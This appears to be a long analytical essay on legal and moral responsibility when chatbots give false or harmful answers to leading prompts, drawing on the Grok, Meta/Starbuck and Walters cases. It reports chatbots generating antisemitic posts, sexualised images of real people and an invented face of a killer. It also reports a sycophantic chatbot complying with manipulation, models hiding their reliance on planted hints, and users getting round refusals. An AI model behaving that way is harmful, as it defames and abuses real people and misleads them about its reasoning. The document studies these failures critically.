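Companies don't always enforce their terms of service. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports that users had made at least 20,000 illegal images with Grok since 25 December 2025, and that little had happened to stop them, although xAI had said it would suspend such users.

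The terms also set out who must indemnify whom, meaning who covers the other's costs if an outsider sues. OpenAI's consumer terms require this only of businesses and organisations, so the homeowner would owe nothing under that clause, while a rival contractor using ChatGPT for his firm might. SpaceXSI requires it of everyone, as far as the law allows. If the builder sued over an answer from Grok, SpaceXSI could in theory bill the homeowner for its legal costs, though a court might refuse to enforce that against a consumer, and few homeowners could pay. People who use Grok inside X accept X's terms instead, which also make users responsible for what they type and what they get back, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

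Businesses that rent a model can take on far more responsibility. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses would require the home-repair website to cover SpaceXSI's losses from any outsider's claim relating to the product it had built on the model. Another clause covers claims that an output breaks the law, to the extent that they wouldn't have arisen "but for" the specific prompts of the business or its users. Read literally, this covers almost every answer, because a chatbot answers only when prompted. The website would have to pay for claims arising from the homeowner's leading question, even though it neither wrote nor saw the question.

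SpaceXSI promises much less in return, defending the business only against claims that SpaceXSI's service infringes intellectual property. The contract limits most liabilities to a year's fees, but that limit doesn't apply to the indemnities.

In the same contract, the business promises not to send SpaceXSI personal data intentionally, and to make reasonable efforts to stop its users from doing so, except through a service that deletes each conversation within an hour. A question that names a builder and accuses him of fraud contains personal data. If the website follows the contract, SpaceXSI will have no record of the conversation to hand over, even to a court. Only the website's own copy or the homeowner's could then show how much of the accusation came from the prompt.

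None of these arrangements binds the builder. If he won damages from SpaceXSI, the company could try to recover the money from the website, and the website could try to recover it from the homeowner, but he wouldn't have to wait for those disputes to end. The indemnities matter to him mainly because they give a small deployer a strong reason to settle, or to avoid offering a chatbot at all.

A target who also uses the chatbot may have fewer legal options. OpenAI's terms require private arbitration of most disputes "arising out of or relating to" its services, and SpaceXSI's exclude damages for reputational harm from any output. If the builder had his own ChatGPT account, OpenAI could argue that he had agreed to arbitrate even a claim about someone else's conversation. In 2024 a federal judge ordered arbitration of Jeffery Battle's suit against Microsoft over the Bing summary that confused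 him with a terrorist.

### What European law requires of providers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act gives different duties to "providers" and "deployers". The home-repair website would probably be a provider, because the term includes anyone who has an AI system developed and offers it under their own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for something other than personal activity. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of official answers, says the Act does not cover a private person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. The homeowner therefore has no duty under the Act to label the screenshot.

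The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark generated text, images and sound so that software can detect them. For systems on the market before August, the marking duty started on 2 December, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The mark may not help the neighbours, because people can't see it, and a screenshot loses any mark stored in the original file.

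Deployers must visibly label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2026), a chatbot's news summary doesn't count as published if only the prompter can see it, and neither does a message to a small, closed chat group. Suppose an estate agent copied the chatbot's answer about the builder onto her firm's public page as a warning to customers. She would be a deployer, and the subject would probably be of public interest, since the guidelines include consumer safety and law enforcement. She could leave off the label only if someone had properly reviewed the text, including its facts, and someone took editorial responsibility for it. Correcting the grammar wouldn't be enough.

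This gives businesses a useful choice between checking an answer and disclosing that a machine wrote it. But readers don't learn from the label that the text may be false, and the Hamburg court in the Campact case thought some readers would trust a claim more because it came from an AI. Breaking the transparency rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but none of that money would go to the builder.

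The EU's new rules on sexual images made without consent come closer to deciding how far a user's prompt excuses a company. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, bans providers from offering a system that foreseeably and repeatably produces such images if they have not taken reasonable precautions. Those precautions must allow for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round them without much technical work. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make such images, and accidental output doesn't count. The ban does not cover false accusations.

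### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes companies liable for defective products even if they were not careless. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to put it into national law. Pliauskaite (2024) notes in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that it covers software, including online services and AI systems.

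The directive won't help the builder much, because it doesn't cover harm to reputation. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. The builder's cancelled contracts aren't covered. If the false story made him clinically depressed, he might claim for the illness and the earnings he lost because of it, but he would have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused his illness. Defamation law, which the directive doesn't change, would still be the natural route.

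Under the directive, a user's fault counts differently depending on who suffers the harm. If a patient asks a chatbot how much of a herbal remedy to take "instead of" blood-pressure tablets, follows the answer and has a stroke, a court may reduce or refuse compensation because of the patient's own fault. But it must also consider how the company could reasonably expect people to use the product, and people with mistaken beliefs will predictably ask questions that contain them. An honest leading question therefore looks like a poor reason to reduce compensation, though a court would have good reason to do so if the patient had spent hours getting round the chatbot's refusals.

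If a friend typed the question and forwarded the answer, the friend's carelessness would not reduce what the company owes the patient. The same rule would protect the builder in a claim for psychological illness, since he neither wrote the prompt nor posted the answer. A company also could not rely on its terms of use, because the directive bars contracts from limiting what it owes an injured person, so OpenAI's usual liability cap, the greater of $100 or a year's payments, would not apply to such a claim.

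More than one company may be liable to the same person. A website that puts its own name on an assistant counts as its manufacturer, and the developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component. The injured person could recover the whole amount from either. The developer would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the website's design or instructions, such as telling the assistant to always answer confidently. If both are liable, they can divide the cost under national law and their contract, and a contract like SpaceXSI's would leave most of it with the website.

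## Whom do companies, regulators and the public blame after an incident?

Companies usually say who was at fault long before a court does. X blamed its users after they got its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, whereas Meta apologised after its assistant falsely linked an activist to the riot at the US Capitol. Regulators have mostly pursued the companies. Public opinion varies more, and experiments suggest that it depends on how much of the harm the user asked for and who else could be blamed.

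### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X, made a string of antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Some users were goading it. In one widely reported exchange, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with an account that had apparently celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and Grok named Hitler. The question invited an extreme answer but did not mention Hitler.

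Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to "be manipulated". He was blaming both the product for being sycophantic and users for exploiting it. A few days later, xAI put more of the blame on its own software. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company pointed to an update containing "deprecated code", which should no longer have been in use and had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

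The update ran for 16 hours. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, xAI described Grok in the update's instructions as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and told it to understand the tone and context of what it was answering. Users therefore supplied the framing, but xAI had told Grok to pay attention to it. If someone had tagged Grok in an angry thread about the builder that day, the instructions might well have encouraged an angry reply.

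Old code is probably not the whole explanation. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) notes that xAI had updated Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI also stressed that the faulty update was separate from the underlying language model. That distinction would matter if another company, such as a home-repair website renting the model, had written the instructions, but xAI was responsible for both.

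xAI removed the old code and said it had restructured the whole system. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan, as Maginative reported, and Poland said it would report the chatbot to the European Commission over insults to Polish politicians. Both governments directed their complaints at the chatbot and its owner, although users had prompted the insults.

### Undressing people on request

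At the end of December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit photographs in other people's posts, and many asked it to undress women. Simple prompts were enough. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, found that words such as "her", "remove" and "bikini" were common in the requests. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok publicly posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women.

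X's safety account responded on 3 January. It announced that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", as quoted in Mediaweek's *UK launches investigation into Elon Musk's Grok AI*. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) points out that the company offered no apology for how Grok worked. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

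The comparison with uploading is fair in that both users want the picture online. But an uploader already has the illegal picture, whereas Grok made it from an ordinary photograph of a dressed person and then published it. X's position matches xAI's terms of service, although those terms also claim broad rights over the outputs, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026).

X changed the product within two weeks. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, reports that X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. These quick changes make it harder to argue that only users could have prevented the harm.

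Punishing users would have helped too. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that a few prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse, and found at least partial location data for 20 of the worst. Some of these users lived in places that already had laws against such images. The study also concluded that even basic safeguards can be effective.

American officials blamed both the company and its users. In January, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding, among other things, that it "take action against users who have generated this content", according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026). They acknowledged the role of "bad actors" but described Grok's explicit output as "a feature, not a bug", according to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Pennsylvania's attorney general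 called the users' behaviour "all too predictable" in a statement from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. By this argument, the more predictable the misuse was, the more the company should have done before release.

Britain's communications regulator Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content, so X can't answer the case just by showing that someone else typed the prompt. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October. By then Ofcom had set aside the part about children's access to pornography, because X had fixed the faults Ofcom found. X could still be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue over the rest.

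In July 2026 xAI sued a Grok user, Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he broke its terms of service by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Reuters, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, 2026). At the time, xAI was also defending itself in several courts against people who hold it responsible for what its users make (Stanciuc, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026).

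xAI's account is that Harwood engineered his prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. If so, he deserves far more of the blame than someone who exploited a gap the company had left open. But this doesn't help xAI with the January images, which people got by asking for a bikini.

People in the pictures have sued the company. Two plaintiffs from Wyoming and Wisconsin joined the Tennessee teenagers' class action in July. The complaint accuses the company of failing to share enough information about an alleged perpetrator with the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026), so the plaintiffs blame the user as well. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon also sued in November, Barmann (2026) reported in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*. No court appears to have decided yet who is liable for the images.

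In a January YouGov poll, 87% of British respondents said that AI firms should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images of adults, and 96% said the same of images of children. YouGov did not ask how much blame belonged to the people who requested the images.

### The face behind the mask

On 7 January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Within hours, X users were asking Grok to "unmask" the agent in stills from eyewitness videos, and Grok produced pictures of a man with a bare face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) quotes Hany Farid, a specialist in digital images, who says such tools tend to "hallucinate facial details". The request depended on the stills showing the agent's real face. They didn't, so Grok could comply only by inventing one, just as ChatGPT could summarise the document behind Frederick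 Riehl's link only by making it up.

People then posted the invented face without the request. One caption read "Has anyone seen this guy?" The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) traced the pictures to Grok and to screenshots of a video in which the agent wore a mask. The face was a computer's guess at what was under the mask, but without the request it seemed to be a photograph identifying a killer. The person who typed the request could have known it was a guess, but most people who saw the picture could not.

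The face circulated with the name "Steve Grove", whose origin NPR could not establish. The name belonged to at least two people who had nothing to do with the shooting. One was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, whom a crime-news account on X with more than 155,000 followers linked to the killing. The other, Steven Grove, owns a gun shop in Missouri and told PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, that he had never been to Minnesota (Tuquero, 2026, *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*). He woke to find accusations all over his Facebook pages, and Misbar (2026) reports that he received threats and that Meta shut down his account. Journalists soon identified the agent as someone else.

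Grok generated the false face, but there is no evidence that it supplied the name, which did most of the damage to the two men. Whoever attached the name probably bears the most responsibility, followed by the people who repeated it without checking, especially those with large audiences. Still, the false face made the name easier to believe, and Grok could have replied that nobody can recover a face from a photo of someone wearing a mask.

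xAI does not seem to have explained the episode. When the news agency AFP asked about it, the company sent an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies", according to the news aggregator Particle News. No regulator appears to have taken up the unmasking requests. The limit on free image generation two days later would have reduced their number, but the rule X announced on 14 January concerned revealing clothes and did not mention masks.

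### The dealership's screenshot

The screenshot that led Robby Starbuck to sue Meta appeared on X on 5 August 2024. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Activist Robby Starbuck Sues Meta Over AI Answers About Him* (2025), a Harley-Davidson dealer in Vermont posted what looked like an answer from Meta AI. The answer placed Starbuck at the Capitol riot and linked him to QAnon, a conspiracy movement. Starbuck denied the claims the same day.

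Starbuck's complaint, *Starbuck v. Meta Platforms* (2025), alleges that Meta was telling "whoever asked" that he had taken part in the riot and that police had arrested him. If so, the dealer's wording made little difference, because other people were getting the same accusation. The dealer spread the answer and had an obvious motive to believe it, but he did not invent it.

Meta did not publicly blame the dealer or his question. After Starbuck sued, Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, apologised on X and called the errors "unacceptable". He admitted that "the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem", as The Daily Signal reported. The admission supports Google's argument that it is technically difficult to stop a model from repeating a falsehood. It also shows that Meta knew about the falsehood and had tried to correct it before the lawsuit.

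Under the settlement, Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on reducing hallucinations and political bias, according to Legal Reader. Starbuck had a large following and a political cause that Meta had reason to take seriously, so a builder with two cancelled contracts would be unlikely to get similar terms.

The Gemma episode is a clearer example of a model failing on a neutral question. Google objected to who was asking, not to how the question was worded.

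### How people divide the blame in experiments

The public often blames companies for chatbot errors when users have done nothing unusual. In a survey from 2024 or earlier, YouGov asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 countries who was most to blame when a chatbot gives inaccurate information. Most (54%) chose the company using the chatbot, while 26% chose the chatbot's developer and 3% chose the customers. But the survey did not describe customers who had asked misleading questions or passed the answers on.

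Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with British and American participants, who rated each party's blame from 0 to 100 after an AI system hacked bank accounts. The second experiment varied what the user had asked for, with about 50 people in each condition. When the user had asked the AI to make money and the AI had chosen hacking, participants gave the AI 74 on average and the user 50. When the user had ordered the hacking, they gave the user 87 and the AI 47. The second difference was large (0.96 standard deviations), and the first was about half that size.

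The rival contractor who dictates a false accusation resembles the user who ordered the hacking. Someone who asks a neutral question about the builder and gets an answer describing an investigation that never happened is closer to the user who only wanted money. The homeowner falls between these cases, because the leading question contained the accusation but didn't ask for a falsehood. The experiments did not test a case like this.

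People also blamed humans more than AI for the same act. An AI that carried out an order to hack received 47 points of blame, while a human who carried out the same order from an AI received 87.

In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants blamed the developer heavily and the user less, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the fifth, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out the model's instructions. When the user had asked only for money, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. Participants could have given everyone 100, so they didn't have to blame one party less in order to blame another more. If this holds outside the laboratory, a news story that mentions only the homeowner and "ChatGPT"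 will make the homeowner look worse than one that also explains what the developer did.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people can no longer blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, such as one in which criminals cloned a woman's voice to fake her kidnapping. The participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that offered the AI and the AI itself. Then they learned that an AI is not a legal person and can't be legally at fault, and divided the fault again without it.

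In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Whether they did so was at most weakly related to how far they thought AI systems could plan or feel. In the second round, participants shifted at least some of the AI's share to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company, in 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI.

Part of this is arithmetic. When the AI is removed, a juror who raises the remaining shares in proportion gives the user and the victim more too. But in 27% of the verdicts, the user or victim gained more than a proportional increase would give them. One juror gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. After the AI was removed, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%.

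Some American states reduce or refuse compensation when the victim shares the fault. The builder is less likely to be blamed than the victims in these cases, most of whom had contributed to the harm, for example by failing to check whether the kidnapping was real. A jury would find it hard to blame him for a conversation he knew nothing about. If jurors shifted the chatbot's share of the blame to anyone other than the company, it would probably be the homeowner. However, none of the four cases involved defamation, and the participants did not deliberate with each other as real jurors do.

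Posting an answer attracts blame whether or not a machine wrote it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore about a character called Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. Robin had either written the post or had a language model write it, and it was full of either useful information or disinformation.

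Using a standard model cost Robin a good deal of credit for the useful post. On a scale of 0 to 100, credit fell by 25 points among Americans, 19 among Britons and 12 among Chinese participants, compared with writing it by hand. Using a model did not reduce the blame for the harmful post in any of these countries to a statistically significant degree. British participants even blamed Robin 11 points more for using one. (The Singapore comparison is missing because of a programming error.)

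Participants in all four countries gave more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one, though Earp and colleagues warn that they measured the two on different scales. The more reliable finding is that using AI reduced the credit people received but not the blame. One American participant wrote that "if you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility". The homeowner can expect little sympathy for the excuse that a chatbot wrote the accusation, at least from people who know who posted it. Earp and colleagues collected the answers in the summer of 2023, when chatbots were still new to most people, and attitudes may have changed since.

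Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that when people blame an AI system, institutions should treat that blame as evidence of what went wrong, even though the system can't be morally responsible. For example, if people complain that they don't know how a system works, its makers may need to explain it better, and if people complain that it should never have allowed something, the makers may have crossed a moral line. This approach seems useful for the Grok images, where people could see both the requests and the results. It is less useful when the public has seen only a cropped answer, because people can't blame a prompter they don't know about.

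### What incident databases leave out

Researchers comparing many incidents often start with public databases, which rely heavily on news reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334* covers the unmasking case and cites a single report, from NPR. It records that users asked Grok to "unmask" the agent but doesn't reproduce their requests. It also doesn't identify who first attached the name "Steve Grove", because the report could not establish that.

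The entry lists xAI as the alleged developer and users of X as the alleged deployers, along with "unknown Internet sleuths". It also includes a machine-assigned classification, which gives the main cause as "AI" and the intent as "unintentional". Neither label distinguishes the person who asked for the face from those who passed it off as a photograph. A researcher counting causes in the database would add this case to the ones in which the AI was at fault, although the harm to the two men depended on several human decisions.

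The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news and publishes AI-written summaries of them. One entry, *xAI Sues User for Creating Child Sexual Abuse Deepfakes with Grok AI* (2026), covers xAI's case against Harwood but concludes that the event "highlights failures in Grok's content moderation safeguards". That may be true, but it is closer to what xAI's critics argue than to the lawsuit itself.

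The summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives the number of "non-consensual" images as around three million. The *Times* reported that figure as a campaign group's statistical estimate of all the sexualised images Grok had posted, which did not establish how many of the people shown had consented. Most very probably had not, but the summary added a claim that was not in its source.

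Databases built from news reports also miss unreported incidents. They would probably leave out the builder's story and the many conversations in which a chatbot rejected a false premise. The AI Incident Database groups similar events under the first one reported, so its number of entries is not a count of how often something happens. These records lack the prompts and the failures that nobody noticed, so they can't show how often leading questions produce false answers, or how many false answers would have appeared without one.

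AI Forensics could study users' requests to Grok because they were public. It collected 20,000 images that Grok made for about 8,500 users in the last week of December. Nobody outside the company could do the same for private conversations such as the homeowner's unless users shared them or a court ordered their release.

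## How can one tell, in a single case, how much came from the prompt?

The builder would need the homeowner's whole conversation with the chatbot and an estimate of how often the same chatbot would have invented an investigation if the homeowner had asked neutrally. The conversation shows who introduced the accusation, but to estimate what a neutral question would have produced, somebody has to put both the original and neutral questions to the same model many times and count the false answers.

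### Screenshots, links, exports and logs

The builder probably starts with a neighbour's screenshot, which is the weakest evidence because anyone can crop a picture or alter its words. The law firm Ashurst advises lawyers to be wary of screenshots offered in place of the original file, and of files without metadata, the hidden information about when and how someone created them. It has dealt with claimants who used AI to compile emails as evidence. When it checked the emails against its client's records, it found wrong dates, and phrases that were not in the real emails.

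A genuine screenshot can mislead too. Hare and Zotovic (2026), digital forensics specialists at the consultancy S-RM, warn that a chat on a screen is often only a partial reconstruction of a much fuller record. With a chatbot, the missing parts may include the model's version, the time of each message and any answers the user rejected. Many chatbots let users generate a new answer to the same question, so the homeowner's screenshot might show the fifth attempt.

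Many chatbots also let users create a link to a conversation. A link is harder to fake because the company's website displays the text. But the homeowner decides whether to create it and can usually delete it later, and it may leave out rejected answers. Some companies, including OpenAI, let users download a copy of all their conversations. This export usually contains more detail than a link, but the homeowner could edit the file.

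The best record is normally the log on the company's servers. In *Walters*, OpenAI gave the court numbered logs of both of Frederick Riehl's conversations, along with his account data and screenshots. The logs are detailed enough to show that ChatGPT took one second to reply that it could not open his link. An independent copy is still useful because the company has an interest in the outcome. Riehl had emailed screenshots to Alan Gottlieb the same day, before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit.

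Companies and users may also dispute whether a record is real. Audrey Mitchell, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, finds that judges have responded very inconsistently to claims that evidence is fake. In one case she describes, Tesla would not admit that a video of Elon Musk was authentic, arguing that famous people are targets for deepfakes. The court criticised Tesla and worried that every famous person could use the same excuse. A chatbot company that still has its log would have even less excuse, since it can look up what its chatbot wrote.

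### What the model received besides the question

The words the homeowner typed may be only a small part of what the model received. The system prompt comes first, and some chatbots add custom instructions the user wrote months ago, details remembered from earlier conversations, or pages they have just found on the web. If the homeowner had spent weeks complaining about the builder to a chatbot with memory, even a neutral question might draw an accusation, and the log of that one conversation might not show why.

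The builder's lawyer should therefore ask for everything the model received. The homeowner can usually find the custom instructions and saved memories in the account settings, though they may have changed since. The company or the deployer has the system prompt and may ask the court to keep it confidential. Retrieved pages are the easiest to lose because websites change. Once the dispute is public, a search may also return news reports about the false accusation, which makes the original conditions harder to reproduce.

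### Getting the records in a lawsuit

If the builder sues the homeowner, he can demand the conversation in discovery. If he sues the company, he can demand its records the same way, as Jane Doe did with OpenAI. Getting them from a company he hasn't sued is harder. An American privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, stops some online services from disclosing the contents of messages in civil cases, and it isn't clear whether the law covers chatbots. The simplest solution may be for a court to order the homeowner to download the export and hand it over.

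Before any of that, the builder should write to the homeowner, the deployer and the developer asking them to keep their records. Companies delete data on their own schedules, and a business that rents a model may have agreed to terms that leave the developer with no copy. A court can order a company to keep more. In 2025 a court order in the lawsuit by *The New York Times* required OpenAI to save the conversations of millions of users, according to the news site Kenyans.co.ke. If the homeowner deletes the chat after receiving the letter, a federal judge can tell jurors to assume the chat was unfavourable to the homeowner, but only after finding that the homeowner meant to keep it from the builder.

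Lawyers have become better at obtaining records of chatbot conversations. In the early days of ChatGPT, the research professor Maura Grossman answered the title question of ABA Journal's *Can generative AI prompts be used for evidence?* with "Nobody knows, and there's no good answer". By September 2026, *Washington Post* reporters had found 12 court cases from the previous two years that cited chatbot logs, according to Malwarebytes' *Your AI chats could be used in court* (2026). Prosecutors or opposing lawyers had obtained the conversations, which lack the legal protection of a talk with a lawyer or doctor.

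The public may have to wait longer than the parties to see the record. Part of the record in *Walters* was under seal from November 2024 until a New York University law clinic asked the judge to open it. Neither side objected, and the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Walters Unsealing Order* (2025) found no harm to anyone's privacy that clearly outweighed the public interest.

### Asking the chatbot to explain itself

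A chatbot's own explanation of where the accusation came from is weak evidence, because it generates that explanation the way it generates everything else, treating its earlier answer as more text to continue. If the homeowner asked "Did I put that idea into your head?", a sycophantic model might well apologise and agree. The "admission" of bias in Robby Starbuck's complaint has the same weakness. In *Walters*, ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't read the link and later that it could, although the link hadn't changed.

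Experiments have found that models' explanations often omit the influence of the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which researchers planted hints about the answer in their questions. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. A chatbot could rely on the homeowner's premise and never mention it in its explanation.

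Models also confuse the effects of a prompt with the effects of engineering. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found that Claude models could sometimes detect when he altered the numbers they compute internally to push them toward a concept. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model toward the concept. Four downloadable models often reported tampering anyway, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model that Lindsey had used, and they did not test Google's Gemini. Still, if a model can't tell a suggestive prompt from an engineer's intervention, its report of which one caused an answer is weak evidence.

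Some findings are more favourable to models' accounts of themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites experiments in which models could sometimes state a hidden rule they had learned in training, and others in which models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models could. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) do not count a model's account of how it wrote a creative piece as introspection. But they accept a minimal kind of introspection in a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words.

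If Google had trained a bias into its model, the model's output might conceivably describe it accurately. But nobody could tell an accurate description from an invented one without checking Google's training records, which would be much better evidence than the chatbot's answer. Likewise, Google's usage records are the place to find out how many people received false statements about Starbuck.

### Rerunning the question

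The same prompt can produce different answers because a model doesn't always choose the most likely next word. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the software makes a weighted random choice among possible words whenever the temperature is above zero. At zero it should always choose the most likely word and give the same answer every time, but in practice the answers still vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when two small models were given identical prompts at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini gave distinct answers in about 24% of runs and a Llama model in about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. Many of these differences were probably only in phrasing, but one word can decide whether an answer confirms an investigation.

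The chips that run the model and the number of requests they process at once also affect the result slightly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these effects hardly matter when a model gives a word a probability close to 0 or 1, and matter much more between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that has learned nothing about the builder may often give words probabilities in that middle range.

One rerun therefore proves little, but an expert can use many reruns to estimate how often a question draws a false answer. The expert would put the homeowner's exact question to the chatbot a hundred times, in a new conversation each time, and then do the same with a neutral question. Everything else should match the original, including the model version, the temperature, the system prompt, the remembered details and any earlier messages. The expert should decide in advance what counts as a false answer. Ideally,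 the people scoring the answers wouldn't know which question had produced them.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the neutral question produces 2 false answers in 100 runs and the homeowner's leading question produces 40. If the leading question had been no worse than the neutral one, about 2 of those 40 would have appeared anyway. The share of the false answers that is due to the wording is

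(0.40 − 0.02) / 0.40 = 0.95, or 95%.

This calculation assumes that the leading question never prevents an error that the neutral one would have caused. If it sometimes does, the wording is responsible for more than 95% of the false answers, because subtracting one error rate from the other lets the errors it prevented offset some of the errors it caused.

A hundred runs leave some doubt about the true rates. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of tests, is roughly 0.2% to 7% for the neutral question and 30% to 50% for the leading one. For the share due to the wording, it is about 80% to 99%. This test would therefore leave little doubt that the wording had a large effect, though the exact size is uncertain.

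Even if the neutral question produces no errors in 100 runs, its true error rate could be as high as about 3%, because a model that errs 3% of the time has about one chance in twenty of making no errors in 100 runs. It takes about 300 error-free runs to lower that limit to 1%. The limit matters most when errors are rare. If the leading question produced 4 false answers in 100 runs and the neutral one produced none, the wording would seem to account for all 4. If the true neutral rate were 3%, the wording would account for only 25% of them, even before allowing for uncertainty in the leading question's 4% rate.

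The choice of neutral question can matter more than the number of runs. Suppose the AI invents an investigation 40% of the time with the homeowner's wording, 10% of the time with "Has the state ever investigated this builder?", and never with "Tell me about this builder." The share due to the homeowner's wording is then 75% if the investigation question is the baseline and 100% if the general one is. The investigation question seems the fairer baseline, because the homeowner had heard a rumour and wanted to know about it. A company defending itself would prefer the general one, and an expert should probably report both results.

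The original model may no longer be available. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies change their systems without announcing it, and advises researchers to record the version and date and keep the raw answers. A model that anyone can download is easier to test later. An expert could still put Senator Blackburn's question to the same version of Gemma, for example, though her settings would affect the result. If the chatbot runs only on the company's servers, the builder may need a court order requiring the company to keep the old version or run the test.

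Rerunning the question can also help to answer an accusation of manipulation. If the homeowner's question produces the false answer 40% of the time, the homeowner probably didn't need any tricks. If it does so once in 5,000 runs, a company might suspect that the homeowner edited the picture or regenerated the answer many times. But a popular chatbot answers so many questions that some honest users will receive very rare answers, so the log would be better evidence.

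### The failed rerun in *Walters*

Riehl and Mark Walters tried to repeat the error on 4 May 2023, the day after ChatGPT named Walters as an embezzler. Both entered Riehl's exact words, and neither got the accusation again. OpenAI stressed this in its brief and added that Walters knew of no other time ChatGPT had made the accusation.

Two attempts are so few that, even if Riehl's messages produced the accusation half the time, there was a one-in-four chance that neither man would see it. By the standard that gives an upper limit of 3% after 100 clean runs, the true rate could be as high as about 78% after two. The men may also not have repeated the whole conversation, since the brief cites two messages from each man's new log, and ChatGPT first named Walters after Riehl's third.

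The failure shows that Riehl's words didn't make the accusation inevitable. It also gives some support to OpenAI's position that this was a momentary mistake and that other users were unlikely to have received the same story. It doesn't cast doubt on whether ChatGPT gave the original answer, which is in OpenAI's log.

OpenAI's report that the same mistake did not recur also does not show that ChatGPT would have been safe for other people. A model that accused a different person each time would not repeat the mistake either, but it would be more dangerous than one that always accused Walters.

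The rerun can't separate Riehl's contribution from the model's either, because nobody tried a different wording. The closest comparison was his first conversation, in which he pasted parts of the real complaint and got an accurate summary, but that was one run. Even if the accusation was rare, the prompt could have been responsible for it. If Riehl's messages produced a false accusation in 2% of runs and a pasted document did so in 0.1%, the messages would account for 95% of the false accusations.

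### Has the risk more than doubled?

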